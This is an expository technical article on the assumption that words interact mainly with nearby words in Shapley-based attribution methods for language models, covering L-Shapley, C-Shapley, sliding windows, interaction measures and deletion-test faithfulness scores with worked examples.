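# The assumption that words interact mainly with nearby words, in attribution methods for language models

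## What the assumption says and why attribution methods use it

A language model turns a text into a prediction, which may be a label such as "negative review" or a probability for each word that could come next. Attribution methods explain a single prediction by scoring how much each part of the input contributed to it. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) sorts these methods into families. Some trace gradients back from the output to the input, some follow how the network mixes information between words, and some alter the input and record how the prediction changes. Methods that alter the input usually mask words, either by replacing them with a neutral token or by deleting them.

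Words act in combination, so masking has to test them together, but even a text of modest length has far more combinations than any computer could try. Many methods therefore make the locality assumption, which is that a word or phrase interacts strongly mainly with the words near it. This is probably reasonable for much of English, but papers can state it in a single line that covers several different claims.

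### Scoring words by masking them

Chen, Song and colleagues (2018) introduce the problem with a fragment of a film review: "It is not heartwarming or entertaining. It just sucks." A sentiment classifier labels the review negative, and "not" clearly contributes to this, since the first sentence would be praise without it. But "not" has almost no sentiment of its own and matters because of the words it appears with. If every other word is masked, the classifier should return roughly the score it gives an empty text.

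Quantifying this requires a value function, v. For any subset S of the words, called a coalition, v(S) is a number that the model gives for the text when only the words in S are left unmasked. Chen and colleagues use the log probability of the predicted class. For models that generate text, *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) gives the log probability of a generated token as a typical choice.

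Each masked word has to be replaced with something, and the choice of replacement can change the scores. The 2018 experiments used a padding token. A slower alternative draws replacements from other texts and averages the results. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, show how much the choice can matter with a model that multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1. If an absent input is represented by 0 in both cases, each input gets a score of one half. If the first input's neutral value is 1 instead, the first gets a score of 0 and the second gets 1, although neither the model nor the prediction has changed. Masking also produces texts that no one would write, and Ferrando and colleagues list the model's unreliable behaviour on such inputs among the known weaknesses of masking.

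With a value function in hand, the marginal contribution of word i to a coalition S is v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), the change in the model's score when the word joins the coalition. A word has one marginal contribution for every coalition of the other words, and they can differ wildly. Adding "not" to an empty text does little; adding it to "heartwarming" reverses the meaning. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing a group's winnings among its members, averages them all. For word i in a text of n words:

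φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every coalition S that leaves out word i, and |S| is the number of words in S. If the n words are added to the text one at a time in random order, the weight is the chance that the words added before word i are exactly those in S. With three words, the empty coalition has weight 1/3, each of the two one-word coalitions has weight 1/6, and the two-word coalition has weight 1/3.

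Shapley proved that only this average meets four conditions at once. The scores add up to the difference in value between the full text and the empty one. Interchangeable words get equal scores. A word that never changes the value gets a score of zero. If one value function is the sum of two others, each word's score under it is the sum of its scores under those two.

Leave-one-out, a rule that needs less computation, masks only one word at a time. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) gives a small example where it goes wrong. Suppose the model's score is 1 when two features are both present and 0 otherwise. Removing either feature lowers the score by 1, so leave-one-out credits each with 1, for a total of 2, even though the score is only 1. The Shapley value credits each with one half.

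### Interaction between two words

The trouble in that example comes from interaction, the part of two words' joint effect that is not the sum of their separate effects. Four runs of the model are enough to measure it for one pair:

interaction = f(both) − f(first) − f(second) + f(neither)

Here f is the value function, evaluated with only the named words of the pair unmasked. Suppose a model scores the phrase "not good" on a scale where positive means a favourable review. In this invented example, the score is 0 with neither word, −0.3 with "not" alone, +2.0 with "good" alone and −1.5 with both. The separate effects add up to +1.7, so the interaction is −1.5 minus 1.7, or −3.2. Each word's Shapley value is its separate effect plus half of the interaction, which gives −1.9 for "not" and +0.4 for "good". An attribution score for one word therefore contains a share of its interactions, and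 a method that misses an interaction will misstate the scores of both words.

In a longer text, the measured interaction between two words depends on which other words are left unmasked, and researchers have handled this differently. Chen, Zheng and Ji (2020), in *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection*, present HEDGE, which repeatedly splits a text where the interaction is weakest. In its exact form, their interaction score averages the four-term difference over all coalitions of the remaining text, with Shapley-like weights. Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues (2024), in *Knowing Your Nonlinearities*, keep the rest of the sentence in place and mask one word, then the other, then both. They divide the size of the resulting difference by the size of the model's unmasked output, which makes scores comparable across sentences but removes their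 sign.

The size of an interaction also depends on whether it is measured in probabilities or log probabilities. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that a class has probability 0.1 with neither word, 0.2 with either one and 0.4 with both. Each word doubles the probability whether or not the other is present, so the interaction in log probabilities is zero. In plain probabilities it is 0.4 − 0.2 − 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.1. The 2018 work uses log probabilities and HEDGE uses probabilities, so a claim that distant words "hardly interact" applies only to a particular value function.

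### The cost of counting every coalition

Each word is either masked or not, so n words give 2ⁿ coalitions, and each needs at least one run of the model. Naudot and colleagues point out that this figure holds only if the program stores and reuses every result. Without storage, the number of runs is roughly n times larger.

The locality assumption reduces the number of model runs needed. Suppose a word is scored by varying only that word and two neighbours on each side, with everything farther away masked. Five words make 2⁵ = 32 coalitions. Half of these were already run for the preceding word, which leaves about 16 new runs per word. The table also counts unbroken spans of text, since some methods use only those.

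| Words in the text | All coalitions | Two neighbours on each side | Unbroken spans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | about 160 | 55 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | about 320 | 210 |
| 300 | about 2 × 10⁹⁰ | about 4,800 | 45,150 |

At a thousand model runs a second, exact computation takes about a second for ten words and about seventeen minutes for twenty. No hardware could do it for three hundred. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at around 20 features.

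Ordinary test texts reach or exceed that limit. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) reports a median length of 19 words for its longer sample from SST-2, a collection of sentences from film reviews, and 132 words for full IMDB reviews, after dropping texts too long for its models. The average IMDB review in the 2018 work has 325.6 words.

Instead of assuming locality, a method can draw coalitions or word orders at random and average over the sample. Chen and colleagues object that such estimates vary a great deal when few samples are drawn, and that long inputs need a great many samples. This is a real drawback, but sampling error shrinks with more computing time. The error from ignoring distant words remains until someone widens the neighbourhood, and going from two words on each side to five increases the number of runs per word from 16 to 1,024.

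### Three claims under one name

In HEDGE, Chen and colleagues assume that "a word or phrase usually has strong interactions with its neighbours in a sentence". They cite three earlier works for this assumption and compute interactions using only a few neighbouring spans. One, the 2018 work, offers an intuition drawn from the "not heartwarming" fragment and theorems that hold if the text meets certain statistical conditions. The other two, by Singh and colleagues and by Jin and colleagues, are 2019 papers on building explanations out of phrases.

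Taken literally, the claim that nearby words interact strongly also does not quite justify leaving distant words out of the computation. That requires distant words to interact weakly, which may be false even when nearby words interact strongly.

Behind the line there are at least three claims, which are easy to run together.

The decay claim is that interaction strength falls with distance. One can check this for a given model by measuring the interaction of many pairs of words and comparing near pairs with far ones. Singhvi and colleagues did this for the language models GPT-2 and BERT and found that average interaction strength fell steadily as the distance between the words increased. But if one distant pair in fifty interacts strongly, the average at that distance can still be small, and the explanation of the text containing that pair will be wrong.

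The neighbours-only claim is that a word can be scored accurately by varying only the words near it. This can fail even if interactions weaken with distance, because many weak interactions can add up. In a 300-word review, for example, a word might have an interaction of 1 with each of its four nearest neighbours and 0.02 with each of the other 295 words. The distant interactions would then total 5.9, against 4 for the near ones. If the distant interactions had mixed signs, they could instead cancel, and ignoring them would do little harm. We cannot tell whether they add up or cancel just from knowing that each is small. The direct way to check the claim is to compare neighbours-only scores with exact Shapley values on texts short enough for those to be computed, or to prove a bound on the difference.

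Methods that rely on this claim also have to decide what to do with words outside the neighbourhood. L-Shapley, one of the two methods in the 2018 work, masks them. The sliding-window version of llmSHAP keeps them all and varies only the words inside the window, which takes 2ʷ coalitions for a window of w words. These choices can cause opposite errors. In the earlier example, where the model's score is 1 only when two particular words are both present, each word should score a half. If those words are far apart, masking distant words gives both a score of 0 because they are never present together, while keeping distant words gives both a score of 1 because the other word is always present. More generally, Naudot and colleagues prove that window scores need not add up to the total and can differ between two features that play identical roles.

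In the review fragment, Chen and colleagues name "heartwarming" and "entertaining" as the words that matter most for scoring "not". A neighbourhood of two words on each side of "not" includes "It", "is", "heartwarming" and "or", but excludes "entertaining", which is three positions away.

The contiguity claim is that the important groups of words form unbroken spans. Methods that explain a prediction by grouping words often build this in as a rule, which Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification Without Connecting Rules*, call the "connecting rule". Under this rule, "not" and "entertaining" in "not heartwarming or entertaining" can share a group only if the group also includes "heartwarming or". Ju and colleagues give a more extreme example from a task in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. The important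 combination is "has a" in one sentence with "available" in the other, and the rule cannot join them until the whole input is a single group.

Contiguity can fail even when interactions weaken with distance. For example, two words three positions apart may interact strongly while the two words between them hardly interact at all. Contiguity can also hold when interactions extend beyond a narrow neighbourhood, as in an eight-word idiom. Evidence for any one of these claims is therefore at best indirect support for the others. A direct test of contiguity runs the same grouping procedure with and without the contiguity rule.

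### Mutual information, syntactic distance and the deletion test

Some of the evidence comes from text rather than from models, and the usual measure there is mutual information, the degree to which knowing one variable tells us about another:

I(X; Y) = E[ log ( P(X, Y) / (P(X) P(Y)) ) ]

E is the average over all pairs of values, weighted by how often each pair occurs. The ratio compares the actual frequency of a pair with the frequency it would have if the two variables were independent. For example, if two words each fill one position in 100, they would occur together at a given spacing once in 10,000 times by chance. If they actually occur together 50 times in 10,000, the ratio is 50 and its logarithm is about 5.6 bits. Mutual information is zero exactly when the two variables are independent. Conditional mutual information measures how much information X still provides about Y once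 other words are known.

Mutual information describes which words occur together in a body of text. It is easy to confuse with interaction, which describes how a model uses those words together. Two statistically independent words can still interact strongly in a classifier, and a model can also not use a clear dependence in the text.

Distance can also be measured in a dependency tree, where each word except one is linked to the word it depends on, such as a subject to its predicate or an object to its verb. The syntactic distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. In "The film that my brother recommended to everyone was dull," the words "film" and "dull" are eight positions apart, but a single link joins them in Universal Dependencies, a widely used annotation scheme. The adjacent words "everyone" and "was" are four links apart. A model that follows grammar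 might well satisfy the decay claim when distance is counted in links but violate it when distance is counted in positions.

Finally, comparisons between attribution methods mostly rest on the deletion test. Its aim is to estimate faithfulness, how well an explanation reflects what the model actually computes. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, introduced the standard score for images. They destroyed small regions of a picture one after another, starting with the region that the explanation ranked highest, and tracked the fall in the classifier's output. The score is the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC:

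AOPC = 1/(L + 1) × ⟨ Σ [ f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾) ] ⟩, summed over k = 0 to L

Here x⁽⁰⁾ is the intact input, x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the input after k removals, L is the number of removals, and the angle brackets mean an average over the data set. A higher score means the prediction collapsed sooner, which counts as evidence for the explanation.

Work on text often uses the same name for something simpler. Chen and colleagues, in the HEDGE paper, and Ju and colleagues both remove the top k per cent of words once and average the fall in the predicted class's probability over N texts:

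AOPC(k) = (1/N) Σ [ p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | x without its top k% of words) ]

This is a single point on the curve, not an area. If the probability of the predicted class ŷ drops from 0.9 to 0.4, that text contributes 0.5. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026), on attribution in large language models, combines removals of 5, 10 and 20 per cent and reverses the sign, so more negative values are better. Comparing AOPC figures from different papers therefore requires checking which formula each paper uses.

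The result also depends on how words are removed. At 20 per cent on one of their two data sets, Ju and colleagues found that leave-one-out scored better than L-Shapley (43.3 to 41.0) when padding replaced the removed words, but worse (42.0 to 45.6) when the words were deleted. *ICE* (2026) also concludes that faithfulness results depend on the removal method.

Interactions between inputs affect the highest AOPC an explanation can reach. Edin and colleagues compare two toy models with four inputs, in which one half of the inputs carries more weight than the other. In the first model, either member of a pair is enough to keep the pair's contribution, and the best possible AOPC is 0.6. In the second, both members are needed, and the best possible AOPC is 0.925. A perfect explanation of the first model would therefore score lower than a perfect explanation of the second, so raw AOPC is suitable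 for comparing methods on one model but not for comparing different models.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that two common criteria can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders, even on one model. One criterion is how much the model's output falls when the selected words are deleted, and the other is how little it falls when only those words are kept. The deletion test is also hard to use for judging the locality assumption, because it scores a ranking of words and not the links between them. A method can miss the link between "not" and "entertaining" and still rank both words near the top, without lowering its score.

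## The mathematical conditions for ignoring distant words

The deletion test is a poor way to check the locality assumption, so a proof would be useful. In *L-Shapley and C-Shapley*, Chen, Song and colleagues (2018) proposed two ways of scoring a word from its neighbours. They proved that both scores are close to the Shapley value if distant words carry little information about the word being scored. The theorems are perhaps most useful for showing how much one has to assume. Ordinary text is unlikely to meet their conditions, and the theorems also concern a slightly different quantity from the one that masking produces. A simpler condition covers masking, but it is a condition on the model, so studying text alone cannot confirm it.

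### Two scores computed from neighbours

Let N be the neighbourhood of word i: the word itself and every word at most k positions away. In the middle of a text it has 2k + 1 words. L-Shapley (the L is for "local") is the Shapley value that word i would have if the text consisted only of this neighbourhood, with everything else masked:

L(i) = Σ [ |S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

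The sum runs over every coalition S of the word's neighbours, and m is the number of words in N. This is the ordinary Shapley formula with m in place of n. Scoring all n words of a text takes about 2²ᵏ × n runs of the model.

C-Shapley (for "connected") uses only unbroken spans:

C(i) = Σ [ 2 / ((u + 2)(u + 1)u) ] × [ v(U) − v(U without i) ]

Here U is any unbroken span inside N that contains word i, and u is the number of words in U. For "not" in "It is not heartwarming or entertaining", with two neighbours on each side, L-Shapley uses 16 coalitions of neighbours. C-Shapley uses nine spans, from "not" alone up to "It is not heartwarming or". Chen and colleagues argue that a coalition such as "It not heartwarming" rarely appears in real text and that the model may not be able to interpret it. C-Shapley leaves it out because they expect "not" to contribute about as much there as in "not heartwarming".

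C-Shapley does not completely avoid broken text. For example, taking "not" out of "is not heartwarming" leaves a gap in the middle. Including those cases, it needs about (k + 1)² runs per word if every result is stored. That is 9 runs for k = 2 and 36 for k = 5, compared with 16 and 1,024 for L-Shapley.

The weights in C-Shapley come from adding the words of a text in random order, as with the Shapley value. When word i is added, it forms an unbroken span with any neighboring words already present. This span is exactly U when the other u − 1 words of U are added before i and the two words that border U are added after it. The probability of this is (u − 1)! × 2! / (u + 2)!, which is the weight in the formula.

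This argument assumes that U has a bordering word on each side. A span at one end of a text has only one, and its weight should be 1/(u(u + 1)). A span that covers the whole text has none, and its weight should be 1/u. The published formula uses the two-sided weight everywhere, so in a one-word text it gives the word only a third of its Shapley value. In longer texts, the weights also add up to less than 1, because the formula drops every span that reaches outside the neighbourhood and does not reassign its weight. With one neighbour on each side, they add up to 8/15, so a word that always adds exactly 1 to the score would get 8/15.

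The remedy is to treat the neighbourhood as if it were the whole text and correct the weights at its ends. The theorem about C-Shapley needs this correction. The 2018 experiments may not have been affected much, since they estimated C-Shapley by regression instead of using the formula directly.

### What the two theorems require

Both theorems measure dependence by absolute mutual information:

Iₐ(X; Z) = E | log ( P(X, Z) / (P(X) P(Z)) ) |

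Absolute mutual information is calculated like ordinary mutual information, but it averages the absolute value of each logarithm, so positive and negative terms cannot cancel. It is never smaller than ordinary mutual information, and it is much larger when dependence is weak. For example, two fair bits that agree 51 per cent of the time have about 0.0003 bits of ordinary mutual information but about 0.029 bits of absolute mutual information, which is about 100 times as much. Low ordinary mutual information is therefore not enough to meet the theorems' conditions.

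Theorem 1 is about L-Shapley. Suppose that N contains a set S, with word i in it, that meets the following condition for every set U of other words in S and every set V of words outside S:

Iₐ(Xᵢ; X_V | X_U, Y) ≤ ε and Iₐ(Xᵢ; X_V | X_U) ≤ ε

Xᵢ is the word at position i, X_U and X_V are the words at the positions in U and V, and Y is the model's output. L-Shapley then differs from the Shapley value by at most 4ε, averaged over texts. If ε is zero, the two scores are equal.

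In other words, the distant words, taken together, must provide almost no further information about word i. This must hold whichever of its neighbours are already known, and whether or not the output is known.

Theorem 2 adds a requirement for C-Shapley. For any unbroken span within S that contains word i, when the words bordering the span are hidden, everything beyond them must carry at most ε of information about word i, again with and without the output. The average error of C-Shapley is then at most 6ε. This requirement is strong because the span can be word i alone, in which case the word must be nearly independent of the word two positions away when the word between them is unknown. "Neither" and "nor" in "neither heartwarming nor entertaining" violate this.

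### How the proof works

If someone shuffles all the words of a text, the words in the neighbourhood also end up in a uniformly random order relative to one another. The chance that a particular set of neighbours comes before word i is therefore the same in the full text as in the neighbourhood alone. Write m(A) for the marginal contribution of word i to a coalition A, and let A be the set of words that come before i in a random order. Then

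φ(i) − L(i) = E[ m(A) − m(A ∩ N) ]

The error of L-Shapley is thus the average change in the word's marginal contribution when distant words are also present.

Suppose A consists of the neighbours U and the distant words V. Written out, the term in brackets is

v(U ∪ V ∪ {i}) − v(U ∪ V) − v(U ∪ {i}) + v(U)

This is the four-term interaction between word i and the whole group V, measured with U left unmasked. If v is a log probability, Bayes' rule turns it into the difference of two logarithms. The first measures how strongly word i and V depend on each other given U and the output, and the second measures the same dependence given U alone. Their average sizes are the two quantities in the theorem's condition, so the error is at most 2ε when S is the whole neighbourhood. If S is smaller, L-Shapley and the Shapley value are each within 2ε of the score computed from S, so they are within 4ε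 of each other. Moving from all coalitions to unbroken spans adds another 2ε to the bound, which gives the 6ε in Theorem 2.

The last step of the proof uses a stronger condition than it needs. The interaction is small whenever the two logarithms are close to each other, but the theorem requires both to be close to zero.

For a two-class output, the Shapley values of all the words in a text add up to at most one bit on average over texts, so the average word in a 20-word text has a value of at most 0.05 bits. To keep the error bound of 4ε below that, ε must be less than 0.0125 bits. The bound only limits the average error over texts, and the error in a single text can be much larger. An average error of 0.01 bits could mean an error of half a bit in one text out of fifty and no error in the others.

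The theorems average over outputs drawn from the model's own probabilities, while the experiments score only the class the model predicts. With two classes, the predicted one has a probability of at least one half, so the term involving the output can at most double. This raises 2ε to 3ε, which matters less than whether ε is small.

### Dependence without interaction, and the reverse

Chen and colleagues describe their condition as a Markovian structure. In a Markov chain, each item depends on earlier items only through the one just before it. The condition is stricter, because U can be empty, and word i must then be nearly independent of distant words even when none of its neighbours is known. In a chain of bits where each bit copies the previous one with probability 0.9, bits six positions apart still have an absolute mutual information of 0.37 bits. With five neighbours on each side, the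 theorem's error bound could therefore be no lower than 0.75 bits.

Dependence fades with distance in a chain, but it may not in a document, because words far apart reflect the same topic. Suppose half of all reviews are of horror films, and each of two positions, one near the start and one near the end, holds a horror-related word in 80 per cent of horror reviews and 20 per cent of other reviews. The two positions then have an absolute mutual information of about 0.51 bits, however many words separate them. Until the neighbourhood is wide enough to include both positions, the bound remains at least one bit, the most information that a two-class output can hold.

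Yet the model may not combine the two words. If its output depends on neither word and is unrelated to the topic, both words have a Shapley value of zero, and L-Shapley computes both values exactly even though the condition fails.

The reverse can also happen. Suppose two distant words each take one of two values, independently and with equal probability, and the output is 1 exactly when the values differ (the exclusive-or function, or XOR). Measured in bits, v is −1 for the empty text, −1 with either word alone and 0 with both. A word contributes nothing if added first and one bit if added second, so each has a Shapley value of half a bit. L-Shapley never evaluates the two words together, so it gives each a score of zero.

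The two words are independent, so their absolute mutual information is zero without the output. But once the output is known, each word determines the other, and this value rises to one bit. So ε is at least one bit. Theorem 1 still holds, but its error bound is at least four bits, which is too large to be useful here.

Although XOR is an artificial function, it shows why counting which words occur together in a large body of text can't fully support the locality assumption. Such counts would show no connection between these two words. They can provide evidence about only the half of the condition that leaves out the output.

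Checking the full condition directly would be very difficult. In a 20-word text, each choice of S leaves 2¹⁹ (about 524,000) combinations of U and V, and each combination requires an estimate of how several words vary together. Chen and colleagues do not report an estimate of ε for the text collections in their experiments.

### True conditional probabilities and padding

The theorems also assume that v(S) comes from the true probability of the output given the words in S, which differs from what is computed in practice. A reader who sees "It is ___ heartwarming" can partly guess the missing word from the words around it, and a true conditional probability would take account of that context. Replacing the word with padding ignores the context. Drawing replacements from other texts is slower and has the same problem, because it selects them without regard to the remaining words.

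This choice changes what a Shapley value measures. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (2019) describes several versions in the literature, including one that retrains the model on every subset of the features and one that takes the conditional expectation of a fixed model.

A small example shows the effect on L-Shapley. Word A takes one of two equally likely values, and the model's output copies it. A distant word B always matches A, but the model does not use B. If padding replaces A, the model gives each of the two possible outputs a probability of one half. The scores, in bits, are as follows.

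| How v treats absent words | Shapley value of A | Shapley value of B | L-Shapley of A | L-Shapley of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True conditional probability | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| Padding | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

With true conditional probabilities, B reveals A, so the two share the credit, but L-Shapley considers each word separately and gives full credit to each. With padding, which is what people use in practice, B has no effect and L-Shapley is exact. The theorem's condition fails by a full bit in this example. This correctly indicates an error under true conditional probabilities, but there is no error with padding.

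Meeting the condition also does not guarantee that L-Shapley will work with padding. The condition applies to real texts, which contain no padding, so it does not limit how a model responds to padded texts. Using L-Shapley in practice therefore requires a different justification.

### A condition that covers masking

Part of the proof can supply one. The formula φ(i) − L(i) = E[ m(A) − m(A ∩ N) ] comes only from counting orders, so it is true for any value function, including one computed with padding. It follows that L-Shapley is exact if, for every set U of neighbours and every set V of distant words,

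v(U ∪ V ∪ {i}) − v(U ∪ V) = v(U ∪ {i}) − v(U)

Ignoring distant words introduces no error if a word's marginal contribution depends only on which of its neighbours are present. If leaving out the distant words never changes that contribution by more than δ, the error is at most δ. This bound holds for each individual text, not just on average. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since differences of opposite sign can cancel.

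Equivalently, the score must be the sum of a part that uses only the neighbourhood of word i and a part that does not use word i. A model that scores every three-word phrase and adds up the scores would satisfy this for k = 2. The film-review classifier in the 2018 experiments partly follows this design, because it applies filters to three words at a time. But even this simple network does not meet the condition exactly. It keeps only the strongest responses, so a distant phrase can displace a nearby one, and it then passes the result through another non-linear layer.

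Whether a model meets the condition also depends on the scale of the score. Suppose a classifier starts from even odds and adds 2 to the log odds of "positive" for each of two words of praise, wherever they appear. The words do not interact in log odds. In log probability (natural log), the score is −0.69 with neither word, −0.13 with one and −0.02 with both. The first word added raises the score by 0.57, but the second raises it by only 0.11 because the probability is already close to 1. Each word has a Shapley value of 0.34, but L-Shapley gives each 0.57 if the two are far apart.

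A long review may contain dozens of such words. L-Shapley would overstate the importance of each one, and its scores could add up to far more than the largest possible rise in log probability. The ranking of the words might still be right, but if the sizes of the scores matter, log odds are probably the safer choice with a neighbours-only method.

The same formula can be used to estimate L-Shapley's error for word i. For each random order of the words, A is the set of words that come before word i, and four runs of the model give m(A) and m(A ∩ N). The average difference between the two over many random orders estimates the error. This would miss a strong interaction that appears only in rare coalitions, unless the number of draws were large. It is still much easier than estimating ε, and it measures the error itself.

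### Unbroken spans and the Myerson value

C-Shapley's counterpart to this condition comes from game theory. In 1977 Roger Myerson introduced a way of dividing winnings among players who can cooperate only if a network connects them. If a coalition splits into disconnected pieces, its value is the sum of the values of the pieces. The Myerson value is the Shapley value of this modified game.

For a text, the network is a chain that links each word to the next. The coalition "It", "not", "heartwarming" splits into two pieces, "It" and "not heartwarming", because "is" is missing. The modified game adds the scores of the two pieces, each measured relative to the empty text. Chen and colleagues note that C-Shapley with padding is exactly the Myerson value when the neighbourhood is as wide as the text. This also requires the corrected weights at the ends. C-Shapley therefore matches the Shapley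 value if a masked word completely prevents the words on either side of it from interacting.

If the condition does not hold, credit goes to the wrong words. Suppose the score is 1 when "not" and "entertaining" are both present in "not heartwarming or entertaining", and 0 otherwise. Each of these two words has a Shapley value of one half. In the modified game, they count together only when "heartwarming" and "or" are also present, so all four words are needed for a score of 1 and each gets one quarter. The total is correct, but "or" gets as much credit as "not". If eight words separated the pair, each of the ten words would get one tenth.

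### Masking or keeping the distant words

L-Shapley masks the words outside the neighbourhood, while the sliding-window version of llmSHAP keeps them, and these choices produce opposite errors. Consider an AND function, where the score is 1 only when two distant words, such as "not" and "good", are both present. Each word should get one half, but masking gives each 0 and keeping gives each 1. HEDGE, by Chen and colleagues, also replaces missing words with padding, and its approximate interaction score is 0 whenever the few spans in the computation do not include both words.

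*Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) presents MExGen, a method for explaining generated text. MExGen drops only the neighbours and leaves the rest of the input in place, and it also gives each word the same score of 1.

Suppose a word adds a to the score by itself and a further c when a distant word is present. Its Shapley value is a + c/2. Masking the distant word gives a and keeping it gives a + c, so both estimates are off by c/2. The results below apply this to the invented "not good" scores from the previous section, with the two words now far apart.

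| | "not" | "good" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside words masked | −0.3 | +2.0 | +1.7 |
| Outside words kept | −3.5 | −1.2 | −4.7 |
| Shapley value | −1.9 | +0.4 | −1.5 |

One method presents "good" as strong praise and the other as criticism. Only the Shapley values add up to the actual score of −1.5.

The average of the masked and kept scores, however, is exactly the Shapley value for both words. This holds whenever distant words interact with word i only in pairs, not in larger groups. In that case, the gap between the two scores is the sum of word i's interactions with distant words. Computing both scores roughly doubles the number of model runs, but this seems worthwhile to find out whether distant words matter.

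A small gap between word i's scores with the distant words masked and kept does not prove that those words don't interact with it, because positive and negative interactions can cancel in the sum. The averaging rule also fails for interactions among more than two words. If the model's score is 1 only when word i and two distant words are all present, and 0 otherwise, word i's Shapley value is 1/3, but the average of its masked and kept scores is 1/2.

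### Sliding windows in llmSHAP

Naudot and colleagues examine which of Shapley's conditions still hold when a method keeps the words outside the window. Their sliding-window method moves a window of w features along the input one step at a time. A feature may be a word or a longer item. The method computes Shapley values inside each window while holding the other features fixed, then averages each feature's values over all the windows that contain it. An input of n features has n − w + 1 windows.

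A feature that never changes the value still gets a score of zero, because every marginal contribution inside a window is also a marginal contribution in the full game. The conditions on the total and on interchangeable features fail.

A counterexample with four features, a, b, c and d, and a window of two proves these failures. The value is 1 for the coalitions {a, b} and {b, c}, 2 for all four features, and 0 for every other coalition. Features a and c are interchangeable here, but Naudot and colleagues report scores of 1/2, 1/2, 1/4 and 0 for a, b, c and d.

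Those numbers follow if the features outside the window are absent. The algorithm in the same paper keeps them, which appears to give different scores. In the window that contains a and b, for example, c and d are always present, so the value rises from 0 to 2 only when both a and b are present, and each gets 1. Working through the other two windows in the same way gives 1, 1, 3/4 and 1/2. The table compares both sets of scores with the exact Shapley values and with L-Shapley.

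| Method | a | b | c | d | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley value | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2 |
| Sliding window, outside features absent | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 | 5/4 |
| Sliding window, outside features kept | 1 | 1 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 13/4 |
| L-Shapley, one neighbour on each side | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 0 | 1 |

The conclusion holds with either set of numbers, because neither set adds up to 2 and both give a and c different scores. L-Shapley's scores have the same two problems.

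Naudot and colleagues also measured how closely the faster methods agree with exact Shapley values in practice. They gave the language model GPT-4.1 mini lists of a patient's symptoms, asked for the most likely disease, and treated each symptom as a feature. The value of a coalition of symptoms was the similarity between the model's answer to that shortened list and its answer to the full one. They compared the faster methods' scores with the exact values using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of scores are proportional to each other.

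Across lists of different lengths, agreement with the exact values varied least for a version that runs every coalition once and stores the result, and most for leave-one-out. A sliding window of three symptoms fell in between. The window's running time grew roughly in proportion to the number of symptoms, while that of the exact computation grew exponentially. Naudot and colleagues conclude that smaller windows do not make the approximation proportionally worse.

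This is somewhat encouraging for sliding windows, but it is weak evidence for locality in language. Symptoms in a list have no grammar connecting them, and their order may be largely arbitrary, so there is little reason to expect neighbouring symptoms to interact more than distant ones. Cosine similarity also ignores the overall size of the scores, and keeping the outside features tends to distort that size. In the four-feature example, keeping the outside features gives scores that add up to 3.25 instead of 2, but their cosine similarity with the exact Shapley values is still 0.99.

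## Attribution methods that restrict interactions to neighbours

Most attribution methods that use the locality assumption adopt it as a working rule, without checking conditions like those in the previous section. Some use it to restrict which words can form a group (the contiguity claim), and others to restrict which words are varied while scoring a word or a pair (the neighbours-only claim). Many of these methods do well in published tests, but hardly any of the tests vary the size of the neighbourhood, so they provide little evidence about the assumption.

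### Building phrases from adjacent words

Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, introduced contextual decomposition, which scores an unbroken phrase instead of a single word. They designed it for the LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads a text one word at a time and updates an internal state after each word. At every step, the method splits this state into β, which comes only from the phrase, and γ, which holds everything that involves any other word. An LSTM multiplies some of its internal quantities together, so the method also has to assign the products to β or γ. A product of two phrase terms goes into β, and a product of a phrase term and an outside term goes into γ. After the last word, β gives the phrase's score.

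Contextual decomposition's score for "not good" includes the interaction between the two words but leaves out their interactions with the rest of the text. In the Yelp phrase "used to be my favorite", the method scored "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative. The four methods that Murdoch and colleagues compared it with scored "favorite" as neutral or negative.

None of this assumes anything about distance, because γ includes interactions with both near and distant words. The contiguity rule came with the next step, automating the search for phrases worth showing. *Hierarchical interpretations for neural network predictions* (Singh, Murdoch and Yu, 2018) extended the scores to other kinds of network and to any group of inputs, adjacent or not. HEDGE cites the 2019 conference version of this paper.

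Agglomerative contextual decomposition (ACD) is a search method that starts by scoring every word separately. It then adds the highest-scoring groups to a hierarchy and forms new candidates by attaching one adjacent word to each group. It ranks each candidate by the change in score from the added word, and repeats these steps until the hierarchy includes every word. For "not very good", ACD first finds that "very good" is very positive, then that adding "not" makes the phrase negative.

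Singh and colleagues give no argument for grouping only adjacent words and do not test this rule. Their method could score "not" and "entertaining" as a group without the words between them, but their search never generates such a group. *PE* (2024), which presents a later method for building such hierarchies, describes interactions between non-adjacent words as a key challenge as texts get longer.

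The change in score also includes the added word's own effect, as well as its interaction with the phrase. In the invented example from the first section, "good" scored +2.0 and "not good" scored −1.5. Adding "not" changes the score by −3.5, of which −3.2 is interaction and −0.3 is the effect of "not" alone. A word with a strong effect of its own can therefore join a phrase without interacting with it.

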